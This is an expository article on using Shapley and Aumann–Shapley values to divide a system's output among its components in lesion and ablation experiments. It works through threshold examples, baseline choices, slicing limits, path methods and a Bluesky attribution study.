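# Aumann–Shapley values and graded lesions: dividing an outcome among the parts of a system

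## Lesions, combinations of components and participation levels

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a jointly produced outcome among those who produced it. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s for players who can win more together than apart. Neuroscientists have since applied it to brain regions, and artificial neural network researchers to neurons and other internal units, to measure how much each part contributes to the working of the whole. The Aumann–Shapley value, which Shapley developed with the game theorist Robert Aumann, extends the rule to participants who can take part by degrees. It adds up each participant's effect on the outcome as all of them increase their participation together from zero to full.

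Applying either rule to a brain or a network requires removing parts of it. Neuroscientists call the removal or weakening of a component a lesion, and neural network researchers call it ablation. Most experimenters remove the component completely. Weakening it in steps gives more measurements but not obviously a better account of what each component contributed, and the account may depend on which steps the experimenter chooses.

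### The lesion experiment as a function

Let N be the set of all components, and let V(S) be the outcome when the components in a subset S are intact and all others are lesioned. V(N) is the outcome of the intact system, and V(∅) is the outcome with every component lesioned. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) ran experiments of this kind on a network of 19 neurons, developed with an evolutionary algorithm to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The outcome was the game score, which averaged 337 for the intact network and 148 for an agent that picks its moves at random. Even this small network has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, subsets of neurons, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled combinations instead of testing them all.

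When a neuron is removed from a neural network, the units downstream still need a value in place of its output. This value is called the baseline. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since zero is not guaranteed to be a neutral state for the unit. If a unit's value is normally around 5, setting it to 0 may itself be a drastic signal. A mean lesion uses the unit's average over a set of inputs, and a resample lesion uses its value on another input. Both keep the network closer to its usual working range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they also delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant.

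Mean and resample lesions can still give different results. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) note that a mean lesion inserts the average value, while resampling averages the effects of many values. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on 30% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the next unit fires whenever it receives more than 0.5. The next unit never fires under a mean lesion, because it always receives 0.3, but it fires 30% of the time under resampling.

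The choice of baseline can affect the measured damage more than the loss of the component's information does. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson lesioned components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and tested it on indirect object identification. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They compared the usual baselines with a constant tuned to do as little damage as possible. For the median component, the tuned constant did 11.1% as much damage as a zero lesion, 33.0% as much as a mean lesion and 17.7% as much as resampling. They call the excess damage "spoofing". The replacement value removes the component's information about the input, but it also passes misleading information to the rest of the model. On this task, then, most of the damage measured with a zero lesion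 comes from inserting the zero, not from losing the component's information. Li and Janson acknowledge, however, that the tuned constant may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task.

### Why single lesions mislead

The usual procedure removes one component at a time and reads the drop in the outcome as that component's contribution. This works when contributions simply add. Consider a system where they do not. Two components each have a participation level, a number from 0 (fully lesioned) to 1 (intact), written s1 and s2, and the output is

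F = max(0, 6·s1 + 2·s2 − 7).

Suppose a unit receives 6 from component 1 and 2 from component 2, and passes on only the excess over 7. The intact output is 1. Without component 1 the unit receives 2, and without component 2 it receives 6. Both are below the threshold, so removing either component lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two effects sum to 2, which is twice the output to be explained.

Backups produce the opposite error. If either of two components is enough to keep the output at 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the effects sum to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat the two situations as AND and OR gates. Lesioning one input at a time in an intact network reveals both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate. Starting from the lesioned network and restoring one input at a time does the reverse. Chen,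 Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function. Most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour start from the intact model, so they recover such gates only partly, if at all.

GPT-2 small has well-documented backups on the task with Mary and John. Three attention heads (units that carry information from one position in the text to another) help to write the correct name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the intact model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the competing one. They found that removing all three heads shifts this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

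Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable, in the intact model, from a component that does nothing. The two can have the same activation, the same single-lesion effect and the same derivative of the output. Because the derivatives can match, weakening the backup slightly while everything else is intact would reveal no more than removing it. To detect the backup, the experimenter has to disturb the primary component as well.

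In the Space Invaders network, removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that this self-connection inhibits neuron 0, which stands for the action "do nothing". Without it, an input from neuron −4 raises neuron 0's activity so much that the agent freezes. If that input is cut too, the score recovers. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first, the Sprague effect, and first described it in cats. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, had already concluded that even simple neuronal systems need to be studied with lesions in combination.

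### The Shapley value

Combinations raise a bookkeeping problem, since a component now has a different effect in each of them. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes his solution as a random queue. The players arrive one after another, with all orders equally likely, and each receives what it adds to the group already there. Its value is the average of that amount over all orders. In a lesion experiment one starts with everything lesioned and restores the components one by one. For n components the share of component i is

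φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of axioms, which textbooks now usually state as four:

- Efficiency, also known as completeness: the shares add up to V(N) − V(∅).
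- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them receive equal shares.
- Null player: a component that never adds anything receives zero.
- Additivity: if an outcome is the sum of two outcomes, each component's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

The two components of the system with the threshold of 7 can come in only two orders. If component 1 comes first, it adds 0 and component 2 then adds 1. If component 2 comes first, it adds 0 and component 1 then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each component a share of 0.5, and the shares sum to the actual output. The two inputs of an OR gate with output 1 also receive 0.5 each, so we can't tell from the shares alone whether both components are required or either one is enough.

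One of Shapley's examples contains both kinds of dependence. Two players each hold a right glove, and a third holds a left glove. A pair is worth a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. Removing one right glove leaves the total at a dollar, because the other can replace it, but removing the left glove reduces the total to zero. The Shapley shares are one sixth of a dollar for each right glove and two thirds for the left.

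*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) applied the rule to lesion data. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used it to find the neurons responsible for a network's performance. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a language model made of many smaller "expert" networks, and found experts specific to particular languages. Because the number of orders grows very quickly with n, such studies estimate the average from a sample of orders; Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000.

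In their results, neuron 0 received the largest share of any neuron, although it had looked nearly irrelevant when removed alone. The Shapley value averages over many badly damaged versions of the network, so a component can receive a large share even if the intact network performs well without it. Averaging also does not correct a poor baseline. Li and Janson observe that one chooses the baseline before computing Shapley values, so any distortions it introduces carry over into them.

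### Weakening a component instead of removing it

So far every component has been either in or out. A graded lesion leaves it somewhere between, say at a participation level of 0.7. In the threshold example this separates two components that binary lesions treat alike:

| s1 | s2 | 6·s1 + 2·s2 − 7 | Output F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
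| 0.7 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Weakening component 1 to 0.7 reduces the output to zero, whereas weakening component 2 by the same amount leaves 0.4 of it. For there to be any output when the other component is intact, component 1 has to stay above five sixths, but component 2 only above one half. The four binary results don't show this difference. They are the same as for any AND gate, so a rule that uses only those results must, by symmetry, give the components equal shares. The weights of 6 and 2 can therefore affect the shares only through levels between 0 and 1. Whether they should is less clear, since the output needs both components.

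In a neural network, a component at participation level s sends on s times its own value plus (1 − s) times the baseline, so a level of 0.7 is meaningless until the baseline is specified. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies this idea to language models that judge statements true or false. Each statement has a partner of the opposite truth value that differs only in the attribute it asserts. The paper places a neuron's value on a "dose" axis, where +1 is its value on the statement, −1 is its value on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint. With the partner's value as baseline, dose λ corresponds to participation level (1 + λ)/2. Zero and mean lesions also have positions on this axis, but these vary from prompt to prompt, so two experimenters who both "remove" a neuron may be applying different doses.

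Ahmad and colleagues used the axis to study how backups work. In each of four models they varied the one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict, and measured how 81 downstream units responded. The contributions of 68 units changed in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these units contributed more as the main signal faded. Lines they fitted on three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses to within a median of 9% of each unit's response range. These units look more like a counterweight, whose steady pull becomes visible when the opposing weight is removed, than a backup that stays idle and then switches on. An experimenter who only removes the neuron gets one point on the curve, which is not enough to distinguish a linear response from a sudden switch.

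The same authors examined the GPT-2 small circuit that Gong and colleagues describe as having dormant backups. Of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, seven followed the straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights, so "dormant" seems the wrong word for at least those heads. But the straight line holds only between doses of +1 and −1, and the response levels off beyond −1. The authors had selected the 81 units for their links to words of truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not apply to other units.

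### Three meanings of "partial"

The literature uses "partial" for at least three different interventions. One is the scaling just described, which Li and Janson call partial ablation when they search for circuits by mixing a component's own value with a replacement. As long as the level stays above 0 and the baseline is fixed, scaling destroys no information about the input, because anyone who knows the level and the baseline can recover the original value. Scaling changes how strongly the component affects downstream units, and in a system with thresholds that can be enough to suppress the output.

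Adding noise has a different effect from scaling. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest using noise to lesion the information in a neuron while leaving the neuron in place. In the threshold example, scaling component 2 to 0.7 lowers its contribution from 2 to 1.4 and the output from 1 to 0.4. Noise that raises or lowers the contribution by 0.6 with equal probability gives outputs of 1.6 and 0.4. The average output is still 1, although the output has become unreliable.

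Li and Janson define an ablation as total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it may depend on the input. Zero, mean and resample lesions are total in this sense, as is replacement with their tuned constant. Adding noise is partial because the noisy value still depends on the original. A counterfactual lesion is also partial. It replaces the component's value with its value on a matched input, such as the sentence about Mary and John with other names. This removes the original value completely, and the component's participation level is 0, but the replacement still carries the structure of the original sentence, including the fact that a name comes next, which the model can still use.

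## What the mathematics says when components take part by degrees

Binary lesions give the outcome only where every component's participation level is 0 or 1. For n components, those points are the 2ⁿ corners of a cube. When components take part by degrees, dividing the outcome also requires its value inside the cube. A level of 0.7 there can mean either a 70% chance that the component is fully present or that the component is always present at 70% of its strength. The same averaging of marginal effects gives the ordinary Shapley value if levels are chances and the Aumann–Shapley value if they are strengths.

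### Levels as chances

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen filled in the cube with averages. Each component i is present with probability si, independently of the others, and the value at that point is the average outcome. This is the multilinear extension, which Giménez and Puente, in *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value*, write as

M(s1, …, sn) = Σ V(S) × Π si × Π (1 − sj).

The sum runs over all sets S of components, with i running over the components in S and j over the rest. The two products multiplied together give the probability that exactly the components in S are present. "Multilinear" means that M changes linearly with each level when the others stay fixed.

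In the running example, F = max(0, 6·s1 + 2·s2 − 7), the output is 1 when both components are intact and 0 in the other three binary cases. Only one term of the sum is nonzero, so M = s1·s2.

To recover the Shapley value, take the partial derivative of M with respect to si. This is the average amount that component i adds to a random set of the other components. Now let every other component be present with the same probability t. A particular set S of them then occurs with probability t^|S| × (1 − t)^(n − 1 − |S|), and averaging over all values of t gives

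∫₀¹ t^|S| (1 − t)^(n − 1 − |S|) dt = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!.

The right-hand side is the weight of S in Shapley's formula. Integrating ∂M/∂si along the main diagonal of the cube, where all levels equal t, therefore gives the Shapley value. In the example, ∂M/∂s1 = s2, which equals t on the diagonal, so component 1 gets the integral of t from 0 to 1, which is 0.5. Component 2 also gets 0.5. Giménez and Puente note that the derivatives at the midpoint alone, where every component is present half the time, give the Banzhaf value instead. Its shares need not add up to the total.

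The extension has a value at every level, but every value is calculated from the binary outcomes. An experimenter who removes a component completely on a random 30% of trials and averages the results is measuring M, and could have calculated the same number from the results of complete lesions.

### Levels as strengths

Scaling a component produces outcomes that no binary lesion determines. The running example shows how far the two readings can differ:

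| s1 | s2 | Levels as chances: s1·s2 | Levels as strengths: F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Aumann–Shapley value applies the diagonal integral to F itself:

AS(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂si (t, …, t) dt.

As all the components rise together from 0 to 1, the derivative at each moment gives the effect of strengthening component i slightly on its own. By the chain rule, the derivatives of all the components sum to the rate at which the outcome changes along the diagonal. The shares therefore sum to F(1, …, 1) − F(0, …, 0), as efficiency requires.

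On the diagonal the example reduces to max(0, 8t − 7), which stays at zero until t = 7/8. In the last eighth of the path the derivative is 6 for component 1 and 2 for component 2, so the shares are 6 × 1/8 = 0.75 and 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, in the same ratio as the weights. These shares measure how much each component contributes while the output is rising, whereas the equal Shapley split measures how much each adds when it is added all at once.

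### Scaling one component at a time

The simplest graded experiment weakens one component in steps and leaves the rest alone. It produces a curve, but its marginal effects add up to nothing new. Hold every other component at some fixed level, and write c for those levels. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂si (si, c) dsi = F(1, c) − F(0, c).

The right-hand side is the effect of removing component i completely with the others held at c. If c means "all intact", this is the effect of an ordinary single lesion. The shape of the curve between the two ends does not affect the result.

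In the example, the curve for component 1 rises with a slope of 6 over the last sixth of its range, and the curve for component 2 rises with a slope of 2 over the last half. Each curve rises by 1 in total, so the outcome is counted twice, as it is with single binary lesions.

The curve does contain information that its endpoints lack, such as the two thresholds. One summary of the curve is the average damage over all levels, which is 11/12 for component 1 and 3/4 for component 2. This average distinguishes the components, but it does not divide the output between them, because the two values sum to 5/3.

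The same theorem applies to any procedure that finishes raising one component before starting on the next. The steps for each component add up to the effect of switching it from off to fully on, so averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value again, however small the steps are. Grading can change the shares only if at least two components are at intermediate levels at the same time.

### Crowds of negligible players

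Aumann and Shapley arrived at the diagonal by studying games with very many players, not lesions. Aumann and Shapley (1970) recall in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* that the value was originally defined only for games with finitely many players. But many economic situations involve crowds in which nobody matters individually. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, gives the examples of a company with a few major stockholders and an "ocean" of minor ones, and of a few large firms facing a mass of consumers. If the crowd is a continuum, one person's arrival adds exactly nothing, so there are no positive amounts to average over Shapley's random queue.

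Aumann and Shapley worked with rates. They called a game non-atomic if no single player carries any weight. Mertens (1983), in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, credits their 1974 book with defining the value for such games and proving that it exists, is unique on several important classes, and obeys the diagonal formula. The axioms are linearity, symmetry, efficiency and positivity, and they resemble those for finite games. Positivity requires that nobody receives a negative share if adding players never lowers the outcome. Neyman adds that no value exists on the space of all games with a continuum of players, so the theory has to be restricted to particular classes of games.

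*Values and Derivatives* explains the formula using a "perfect sample". A perfect sample of size t contains the fraction t of every kind of player. Each player's value is what it adds to such a sample, averaged over all sizes from 0 to 1. If an infinite crowd of players arrives in random order, those present at any moment form a perfect sample, because no kind can be over-represented among them. In a cube whose axes measure how much of each kind is present, perfect samples are the points on the diagonal.

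A component with a participation level fits this picture if we treat it as a mass of tiny contributors. In the example, the contributors in component 1 together supply 6 units, and those in component 2 together supply 2. A component's level is the fraction of its contributors that are present, and its share is the sum of their shares.

### From slices to the diagonal

The Aumann–Shapley method also has a version with finitely many players. Sprumont (2005), in *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method*, studies people who each order a whole number of units of a different good and must share the total cost. He treats every unit as a separate player, computes the ordinary Shapley value of each, and charges each person the sum of the values of their units.

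We can apply the same construction to the running example by cutting each component into k equal slices and removing or restoring whole slices. Each slice of component 1 supplies 6/k, and each slice of component 2 supplies 2/k. With k = 2, the slices supply 3, 3, 1 and 1. The total is 8 and the threshold is 7, so losing any slice reduces the output to zero. All four slices are equally necessary, and each component still gets half.

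With k = 4 the slices supply 1.5 or 0.5. The output is 1 if all eight are present, 0.5 if only one slice of component 2 is missing, and 0 otherwise. A slice of component 1 adds 1 if it arrives last, which happens with probability 1/8. It adds 0.5 if it arrives seventh and a slice of component 2 comes last, which has probability 1/8 × 4/7. Its expected contribution is 9/56, and the four slices together receive 9/14. The same calculation for finer slices gives:

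| Slices per component | Share of component 1 | Share of component 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| 8 | 0.715 | 0.285 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Limit | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Neyman's Proposition 1 is the general result behind this convergence. It applies when the outcome is a continuously differentiable function f (no jumps or kinks) of one or more totals, to which every player contributes a fixed weight, with the weights scaled so that each total is 1 when everyone is present. For any tolerance ε, there is a δ such that if every player's weight is below δ, each player's Shapley value differs from the diagonal integral by at most ε times that player's weight. Because this bound is proportional to the player's weight, the error stays small even when summed over thousands of slices.

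The proof replaces the random queue with independent random arrival times, one for each slice, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All orders are then equally likely, and at time t each slice has arrived with probability t. The fraction of a component's k slices present at time t has mean t and variance t(1 − t)/k. At t = 7/8, its standard deviation is about 17 percentage points for 4 slices and 1.7 points for 400. As k grows, the slices present when a new one arrives at time t make up a fraction closer to t of every component, and the new slice adds roughly its own weight times the derivative of f on the diagonal. Averaging over arrival times turns this into the diagonal integral.

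The proposition as stated does not cover the running example, which has a kink. But the diagonal crosses the kink only at t = 7/8. The argument works at every other t, and a single point does not affect the integral.

Owen's extension is therefore the case where each component is a single slice, and scaling is the limit as the number of slices per component goes to infinity. The choice between them depends partly on what a component is. A single artificial neuron is usually added or removed whole. A brain region consists of many cells that can be lost separately, and if the cells are roughly interchangeable, losing a random 30% of them in every region comes close to scaling each region to 0.7.

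### When the two values agree

The number of slices makes no difference for some outcomes. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove that the Shapley and Aumann–Shapley shares agree whenever F is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. An additive function is a sum of terms of any form, each depending on only one component.

Both halves of the result follow from what came before. A multilinear F is its own multilinear extension, so the two diagonal integrals are the same. An additive term involves only one component, so by the lone-component result it contributes its binary effect under either rule.

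One of their examples is a firm's bill for a foreign part, which is the product of the amount bought, the price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each factor's change by the bill's derivative with respect to that factor at the final point gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5. The Shapley and Aumann–Shapley rules both assign about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which sum to 86.

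Sun and Sundararajan also prove the converse. If the two rules agree for every possible starting point and end point, F must have the multilinear-plus-additive form. For two components the reason is geometric. Let the interaction at a point be ∂²F/∂s1∂s2, the rate at which the effect of component 1 grows as component 2 rises. The diagonal cuts the square into a half where component 1 is ahead and a half where component 2 is ahead, and

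AS(1) − φ(1) = ½ × (interaction where s1 > s2 − interaction where s2 > s1),

with the interaction summed over each half. In a multilinear function of two components the interaction is the same everywhere, so the halves cancel.

Thresholds concentrate the interaction between components. In the running example, all of the interaction lies on the line 6·s1 + 2·s2 = 7, where the unit switches on. This line runs from (5/6, 1) to (1, 1/2), and three quarters of it lies where s1 > s2. The interaction totals 1, so component 1 gains ½ × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25 over its Shapley share, moving from 0.5 to 0.75. The two rules can differ in this way wherever a network has a threshold whose crossing depends on more than one component. With equal weights, as in max(0, 4·s1 + 4·s2 − 7), the line is symmetric about the diagonal, so the rules happen to agree between these endpoints and give each component 0.5.

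Shapley and Aumann–Shapley shares can also differ when the function is smooth. If a component affects the output through two routes that multiply each other, its level enters as a square. For F = s1²·s2, the binary outcomes are those of an AND gate, so the Shapley shares are one half each. The diagonal integrals are ∫2t² dt = 2/3 for component 1 and ∫t² dt = 1/3 for component 2, because scaling credits component 1 for each of its routes.

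### An application to 1.67 million users

The slicing limit is also useful when a system already has a huge number of small participants, because one integral along the diagonal can replace a Shapley calculation that would take a great deal of computation. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this approach to find which agents drive a collective outcome, such as a surge of attention, in simulated societies where language models play the individuals. Earlier applications of the Shapley value to such societies had covered at most about 1,000 agents.

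The million-scale data are not from a simulation. They cover 1,671,587 real users of the social network Bluesky who were active between April 7 and April 20, 2026. For each of five topics, every user has three features, all on a logarithmic scale: followers, posts on the topic, and replies received on the topic. One of the four outcomes, "heat", is

log(1 + A × B × C),

where A, B and C are the averages of the three features over all users. The baseline sets every feature to zero, and the path scales all features of all users up together.

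The integral for heat has an exact solution. Each feature accounts for one third of the total, and users split that third in proportion to their shares of the feature. Computing this for a million users took about 9 milliseconds, while estimating the Shapley value from 1,000 samples took roughly 15 minutes on the same computer. Heat is a smooth function of three totals, so by Neyman's proposition the two results should be close, provided no user supplies much of any total. Variance, another of the four outcomes, contains only squares of individual users' values and products of pairs. It is therefore multilinear plus additive, and the two rules agree exactly for any number of users.

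The study then compared the full population with panels of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, which it regards as typical of how small simulations choose their agents. These are the shares of heat for a technology topic:

| Group, by followers | All users | 100 visible users | 100 random users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Next 9% | 19.9% | 36.7% | 9.7% |
| Remaining 90% | 76.4% | 52.0% | 89.5% |

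*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* acknowledges that most of this difference comes from who is in the panel. Under a plain average of the features, which involves no interaction, the share of the top 1% still rises from 2.1% to 22.5% in the visible panel. For outcomes that average over users, one common factor always converts the sampled users' small-panel shares into their full-scale shares. The study proves that this guarantee fails for some nonlinear outcomes, and finds no such factor for the three nonlinear outcomes in its data.

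The shortcut is also harder to justify for small panels. In random panels of 100 on the Masters golf tournament, the top group's share was 7.4%, compared with 4.4% in the full population, because one account with many followers could dominate the product of the three averages. An account that large is no longer a small part of the whole. If a single account supplied all the posts and all the replies, and heat were low enough for the logarithm to be nearly linear, scaling would give that account about two thirds of the total and the Shapley value would give it about half, as in F = s1²·s2.

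The shares come from a formula and do not measure the effect of an intervention, since nobody removed a user from Bluesky. The formula also fixes part of the answer in advance by giving a third of all heat to users in proportion to the logarithm of their follower count, even if they never posted on the topic. This favours the large group of users with few followers.

The tests on simulated agents were much smaller, with 10, 20 and 1,000 agents. In the two smaller simulations, the rankings agreed well with sampled Shapley values, with Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders) at 0.80 and 0.96. In the largest, no comparison was possible because the Shapley estimate was too slow to compute. The researchers also replaced thresholds and maxima in the simulations' outcomes with smooth approximations, and they do not claim that conclusions about the smoothed outcomes apply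 to the originals.

Outcomes without an exact solution need numerical integration, which can go wrong if the outcome changes quickly along a small part of the path. The study's usual 30 evenly spaced steps worked for heat. For a neural network trained to imitate heat, the same steps gave shares whose sum missed the total by 39%, because the network's output changed sharply very close to the baseline. Using 120 steps concentrated near zero reduced the gap to 0.29%. Because efficiency requires the shares to sum to the total, a gap shows that the steps are too coarse.

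### Kinks, jumps and what lies off the diagonal

A kink causes no problem if the diagonal crosses it at a single point, but it does if the diagonal runs along it. Suppose the scarcer of two inputs determines the output, as when left and right gloves are made into pairs, so that F = min(s1, s2). When there are equal numbers of each, adding one glove of either kind makes no new pair, while removing one leaves one pair fewer. At every point of the diagonal, the slope in either input is therefore 0 for an increase and 1 for a decrease, so the formula has no single derivative to integrate.

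*The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988), the published version of Mertens's report, handles this by taking the derivative slightly off the diagonal and averaging over random displacements. Component 1 has slope 1 for the half of the displacements that make it the scarcer input and slope 0 for the other half, so each component receives 0.5. The paper also proves that only one probability distribution over displacements yields a value that satisfies the axioms.

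With three inputs, slicing no longer guarantees a unique set of shares. Neyman cites Aumann and Shapley's example of the minimum of three different totals, for which finite approximations have no common limit. If each of three components is cut into k slices that arrive at random times, each component is equally likely to be the scarcest at any moment, so the shares are one third each. Suppose instead that component 1 is cut into k slices and the other two into k² slices. As k grows, the other two stay so close to the diagonal that component 1 is the scarcest whenever it lags behind, which is about half the time. Its share tends to 1/2, and the others tend to 1/4 each. The limit therefore depends on the relative thickness of the slices, even though they all become infinitely thin.

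The diagonal integral fails more obviously when the outcome jumps. Many lesion experiments score only success or failure, so let the outcome be 1 if 6·s1 + 2·s2 is at least 7 and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so the diagonal integral gives both components zero and leaves the whole outcome unassigned. Slicing still works, by Neyman's Proposition 2, which covers games that a group wins once its total weight reaches a quota. If every player is small compared with the quota and with the weight left over above it, the Shapley shares approach the players' weights. As the slices shrink, the two components' shares therefore tend to 6/8 and 2/8, the same 0.75 and 0.25 as before.

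The formula gives the same answer if one integrates before differentiating. If component 1 is raised by a small amount ε along the entire diagonal, the outcome jumps at t = 7/8 − 0.75ε instead of 7/8, so its integral grows by 0.75ε. Dividing by ε gives 0.75 for component 1, and the same calculation gives 0.25 for component 2. In practice, this means comparing the outcome before and after a finite change in level, because the derivative at a single point would almost always be zero.

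Even with this repair, a more basic limitation remains, because only points near the diagonal count. Neyman calls this the diagonal property, meaning that two games that coincide on all nearly perfect samples have the same value. Suppose a task succeeds only if component 1 is at 0.5 or more and component 2 is at 0.6 or more. As the levels rise together, component 1 passes its threshold before component 2 does. Component 2 therefore receives the whole output and component 1 receives nothing, although the task would always fail without component 1. The binary Shapley value gives them half each. If both thresholds were 0.6, finite approximations would again have no common limit.

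Aumann–Shapley shares can miss a backup in the same way. Let F = s1 + max(0, s2 − s1 − 0.5), so that component 2 adds to the output only when its level exceeds component 1's by more than 0.5. With component 1 removed and component 2 intact, the output is 0.5, and the Shapley shares are 0.75 and 0.25. On the diagonal the two levels are always equal, so the backup never switches on and the Aumann–Shapley shares are 1 and 0. No number of measurements along the diagonal would reveal the backup, though the four binary measurements are enough to find it.

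## What the mathematics says about the choice of path

The diagonal is one of many routes from a fully lesioned system to an intact one. In the last example, a route that restores component 2 before component 1 does switch the backup on, and component 2 then receives 0.5 instead of nothing. The shares add up to the whole outcome on either route, so efficiency alone can't determine which one to use.

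### Shares along any path

Let the participation levels follow a path γ(t) = (γ1(t), …, γn(t)), where t runs from 0 to 1, every level starts at 0 and every level ends at 1. The path method for γ gives component i the share

A(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂si (γ(t)) × γi′(t) dt.

This formula adds the factor γi′(t) to the Aumann–Shapley formula. The factor is the speed at which component i's level is rising at time t, so a component receives credit only while its level is changing. On the diagonal every speed is 1, and the factor drops out.

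Efficiency holds for the same reason as on the diagonal. By the chain rule, the components' integrands add up to the rate at which F changes along the path, and that rate integrates to F(1, …, 1) − F(0, …, 0) for every path that doesn't run along a kink.

In the running example, F = max(0, 6·s1 + 2·s2 − 7), the shares depend only on the point (a, b) where the path crosses the threshold line 6·s1 + 2·s2 = 7, provided that neither level ever falls along the path. After that point, the output rises by 6 per unit of s1 and 2 per unit of s2, so the shares are 6(1 − a) and 2(1 − b).

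| Path | Point where output starts | Share of component 1 | Share of component 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component 1 first, then component 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| s1 = t, s2 = t² | (0.898, 0.806) | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Straight line, s1 = s2 = t | (0.875, 0.875) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| s1 = t², s2 = t | (0.858, 0.926) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Component 2 first, then component 1 | (0.833, 1) | 1 | 0 |

A path can cross the threshold line at any point between the first and last rows, so the choice of path can produce any division of the output. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, explain such differences with Stokes' theorem. For two components, a component's shares on two paths differ by the amount of interaction in the region between the paths. Here all the interaction lies on the threshold line, and about 14%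 of that line falls between the straight path and the path with s2 = t², so component 1's share differs by 0.14.

### Every additive method is a mixture of paths

There might be sensible ways to divide an outcome that have nothing to do with paths. For cost sharing, Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof that there are none among additive methods. In a cost-sharing problem, each participant demands some amount of a good, and F is the cost of meeting all the demands. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, set out the conditions of the theorem:

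- Zero demand costs nothing, and a higher demand never lowers the cost.
- The cost function is continuously differentiable.
- Nobody pays a negative amount.

Under these conditions, a method satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom (called "dummy" in this literature) exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods in which no level falls along the path. The weights may depend on the demands but not on the cost function.

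The reason is easiest to see when each component has a finite number of grades. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) studies this version for cost sharing, where people order whole units. The levels form a grid, and a path is a sequence of steps that each raise one component by one grade.

Under any method that satisfies the axioms, component i must receive the same share of two outcomes that respond identically to each of its steps, because the difference between those outcomes doesn't depend on i. Its share is therefore a weighted sum of the changes that its own steps produce. Efficiency requires the shares of all the components to add up to the difference between F at the intact corner of the grid and F at the fully lesioned corner, so the values of F at all other grid points must cancel. They cancel only if, at each of those points, the total weight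 on the steps in equals the total weight on the steps out. The weights therefore form a flow of one unit from the fully lesioned corner to the intact one. Because no share may be negative when F never falls, no weight is negative, and the flow can be separated into streams that each follow a single path.

With two components in four grades each, there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 paths. In the running example, component 1 receives the whole output on 35 of them, half of it on 20 and nothing on 15, so its unweighted average share is 45/70, or 9/14. Treating each quarter of a component as a separate player gave the same share, because every grid path corresponds to the same number of orders of the quarters. If each of n components has only one grade, the paths are the n! orders of restoring whole components, and the Shapley value weights them equally.

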